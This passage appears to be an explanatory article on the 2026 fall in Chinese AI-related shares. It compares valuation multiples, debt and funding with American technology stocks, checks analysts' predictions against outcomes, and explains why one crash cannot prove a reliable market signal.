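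Li's argument depended on the order in which a slowdown moves through the industry:

1. Customers' demand for AI models weakens. Token prices had been falling for three weeks.
2. Shares in the large technology companies and the main AI chip designers fall. America's seven largest technology companies had peaked more than a month earlier and lost 10%.
3. The cost of renting computing power falls. It was still high, but Li thought this was because labs were training models, not because users wanted more.
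4. Makers of chips and electronic parts feel the slowdown last. Their prices were still rising.

Suppliers react late because companies at each stage of the supply chain order extra stock when they fear a shortage, so orders can keep growing after final demand has slowed. Li concluded that investors should leave the industry while the lagging indicators still looked good, according to 金融界's *坚守“老登股”，半夏投资旗下私募产品近一个月下跌超27%，李蓓喊话警惕AI泡沫* (2026). Bo Wenxi, vice-chair of an association of Chinese investors, replied in the same article that some shares were too expensive but the industry's growth was real.

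Both funds had a reason to criticise AI shares, because they had missed the rally and were explaining their losses to investors. Banxia's main fund, which had most of its money in property, consumer, energy and building-materials shares, had lost 27% in about a month. The funds' arguments may still be right.

They did not represent the whole industry. A survey of other Chinese hedge funds' views in May found that four were cautious about AI, four were positive and seven had no stated position, according to Bilanz's *Chinesische Hedgefonds warnen* (2026).

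### How expensive were the shares?

The main argument against treating China's fall as a warning for America is that Chinese AI shares were much more expensive than American ones. This comparison requires some care because two earnings multiples are in common use.

A trailing multiple divides the share price by profit per share over the past year. A forward multiple divides it by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. If a share costs 100 yuan and the company earned 0.40 yuan per share last year, its trailing multiple is 250. If analysts expect it to earn 1.25 yuan per share next year, its forward multiple is 80.

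Reuters put the STAR50 at nearly 250 times trailing earnings at its peak, while *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* put it at more than 80 times forward earnings. Together, the figures imply that analysts expected profits to roughly triple in a year. If profits only doubled, buyers at the peak would have paid about 125 times the next year's earnings, rather than the 80 they expected.

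The Nasdaq 100's multiple of about 30 should be compared with the STAR50's trailing figures. The table shows what would have to change for each index to reach a multiple of 20. If profits stayed the same, the index would have to fall by 1 − 20 ÷ its current multiple.

| Index | Trailing multiple | Fall in price needed | Or growth in profits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR50 at its high | nearly 250 | 92% | to 12.5 times their level |
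| STAR50 in late October | about 100 | 80% | to 5 times their level |
| Nasdaq 100 in late October | about 30 | 33% | to 1.5 times their level |

A multiple of 20 is a useful comparison, though not a forecast. The American government's ten-year bonds yielded 5.08% on 2 December, Xinhua reported, so buyers were paying about 20 times the yearly income. Shares can justify a higher multiple because profits can grow, whereas a bond's payments are fixed. If profits grew by 20% a year and prices stood still, the Nasdaq 100 would reach a multiple of 20 in just over two years and the STAR50 in almost nine.

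American shares therefore had less far to fall, but a 33% drop would still be a severe bear market. The Nasdaq 100 was worth about $39 trillion before it plunged on 5 November, so such a drop would erase about $13 trillion, 27 times the $480 billion lost in China.

The calculation also assumes that American profits won't fall. Many of those profits come from the AI boom, because one company's spending on data centres is another's revenue. If a fall in that spending reduced the Nasdaq 100's profits by 30%, the index would have to fall by 53% to reach a multiple of 20. The greater danger in America may therefore be a fall in profits, rather than the high prices that were the obvious weakness in China.

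### Profits, debt and funding

American technology companies earn far more than the companies in the STAR50. If the STAR50's members accounted for the whole $480 billion loss, they were worth about $720 billion in late October. A valuation of 100 times earnings implies combined profits of about $7 billion a year. The same method gives annual profits of about $1.3 trillion for the Nasdaq 100. The comparison is rough, and the STAR50 leaves out Alibaba and Tencent, but better figures would not close a gap that large.

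Alibaba and Tencent look more like their American counterparts. According to 金融界's account of its letter, Wealspring said that China's internet giants had the capital, computing power and data for AI, and profitable older businesses to pay for it. Yet they were worth far less than their American rivals, and their shares had fallen for a year while their rivals' shares rose. Wealspring, which owned some of them, said it was baffled. Chinese investors had bid up shares in suppliers of AI equipment, not in the large companies that buy it. The collapse in suppliers' shares is therefore weak evidence of what Amazon or Microsoft should be worth.

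Chinese and American companies also financed the boom differently. Chinese chipmakers, robot makers and AI labs relied heavily on state-backed funds and share sales. American companies had larger profits to spend, but hyperscalers and chipmakers had also built up the $3.7 trillion in debt and lease commitments that D'Silva described. That sum equals nearly three years of profits for the Nasdaq 100. Some American AI revenue also depends on circular financing.

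This difference weakens the warning, because profitable companies can survive a long period of disappointing returns. But it is also worrying, because a crash among companies funded mainly by shareholders could not show how much damage debt might do in America. Shareholders who lose confidence can only sell their shares, whereas lenders can demand higher interest or refuse to renew a loan, which may force a company to stop building.

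### How the predictions turned out

By late October, opinion had split. The analysts CNA consulted accepted that the downturn had raised concerns about prices and profitability, but did not think it necessarily meant trouble for the global market.

Goldman Sachs, whose recommendations included Innolight and CXMT, and William Bratton of BNP Paribas Securities were among those who saw a chance to buy. According to Reuters, the optimists argued that a sell-off was unsurprising after such a rally and did not undo long-term market reforms, which had already improved investors' returns, especially their income.

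Wang Zhuo, however, forecast a price war. If that reduced AI suppliers' profits, even much lower share prices could be too high.

| Date | Prediction | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | Banxia: Anthropic's revenue will disappoint by year-end and forecasts of AI spending will fall | Large American companies raised their spending forecasts in October |
| 23 June | Wealspring: a collapse is near, and many popular mainland shares will lose 80–90% or more | The STAR50 peaked a week later. Innolight and Eoptolink lost about 60% by late October |
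| October | Goldman Sachs: buy selected Chinese AI shares | ChiNext, where Innolight trades, fell about 10% from 20 October to 2 December |
| October | Bratton: careful buyers can find opportunities | From late October, the STAR50 lost another 12% by 26 November, but was about 5% up by 2 December |
| 26 October | Reuters: an ill omen for world markets | The Nasdaq fell further, then recovered part of its loss |
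| 26 October | Wang: chipmakers and AI suppliers will face a price war | Some AI models were cheaper, but memory chips had been scarce in the summer |
| 29 October | CNA's analysts: no necessary trouble for the global market | American AI shares plunged a week later, mainly for American reasons |

Wealspring had the best timing, but mainland shares had still not fallen nearly as far as it forecast. A share that has lost 60% must halve again to be down 80%. Shares in two Hong Kong-listed labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, had fallen by about 80%, but Wealspring's forecast was about mainland shares.

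Banxia was right to expect a fall in AI shares, but part of its reasoning was wrong. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon were planning to spend more, and higher spending was one of investors' worries in October. OpenAI's missed revenue targets fit Li's broader point about weak demand, although Li had named Anthropic. The Nasdaq also rose to a record more than three months after Li saw the trigger.

The buying recommendations are harder to judge, because an index doesn't measure how well a careful selection of shares did, and investors who follow such advice usually expect to wait longer than six weeks. The STAR50's rebound also came more from the government's promise of support than from better prospects for AI. The statement by CNA's analysts that trouble isn't inevitable is consistent with almost any outcome.

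Optimism about American stocks also suffered a setback. On 1 December the technology analyst Luke Lango told Xinhua that sellers were "running out of ammunition" because bad headlines had stopped producing new lows. Three days later, the Nasdaq fell 2.37% on the news about OpenAI and Nvidia.

### Why one case can't prove a signal reliable

Share prices often fall, so some falls will follow a Chinese crash by chance. Suppose, using invented figures, that American shares enter a correction within six months of 30% of all dates. A worthless signal would then seem to work 30% of the time. Suppose a good one would work 80% of the time. An investor who thought at first that China had an even chance of being a good signal should raise that chance to 73% after one success:

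0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

Three successes in a row would raise the probability to 95%, if the cases were independent. An investor who started at 20% would reach only 40% after one success.

The crash of 2015 could count as another successful warning, but the American losses then were more likely caused by fears about China's economy, so the two crashes were probably not the same kind of signal. A fair test would also count Chinese crashes that were not followed by an American fall, and American falls that happened without a Chinese crash first. Nvidia's 17% loss in January 2025 is an example of the latter, because it followed a Chinese lab's success.

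Many warnings about AI have faded. After the losses of 4 December, Adam Sarhan, head of the financial platform MarketTerminal.com, said that investors had questioned the strength of the AI boom before (The Brussels Times, *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*, 2026). People tend to remember the doubts that came just before a crash and forget the rest, which can make forecasters look more accurate than they are. Yang Dong's reputation rests on warnings in 2007, 2015 and 2021, but a list of successes doesn't show how often a forecaster was wrong.

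Hindsight also makes it easy to choose the date of a signal. The STAR50 entered a bear market on 20 July and had lost 30% by the end of that month. It then recovered about 16%, reaching 1,788.85 on 17 August after strong earnings from chip companies, according to China Economic Review. At that point, seven weeks before the Nasdaq peaked, an investor watching China for a warning could reasonably have decided that the danger had passed.

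Investors had warnings besides China's crash that AI shares might be too expensive. The Bank for International Settlements warned of an AI bust two days before the STAR50 peaked. In early July, Wu reported a similar warning about a global bubble from Michael Burry, the American investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis.
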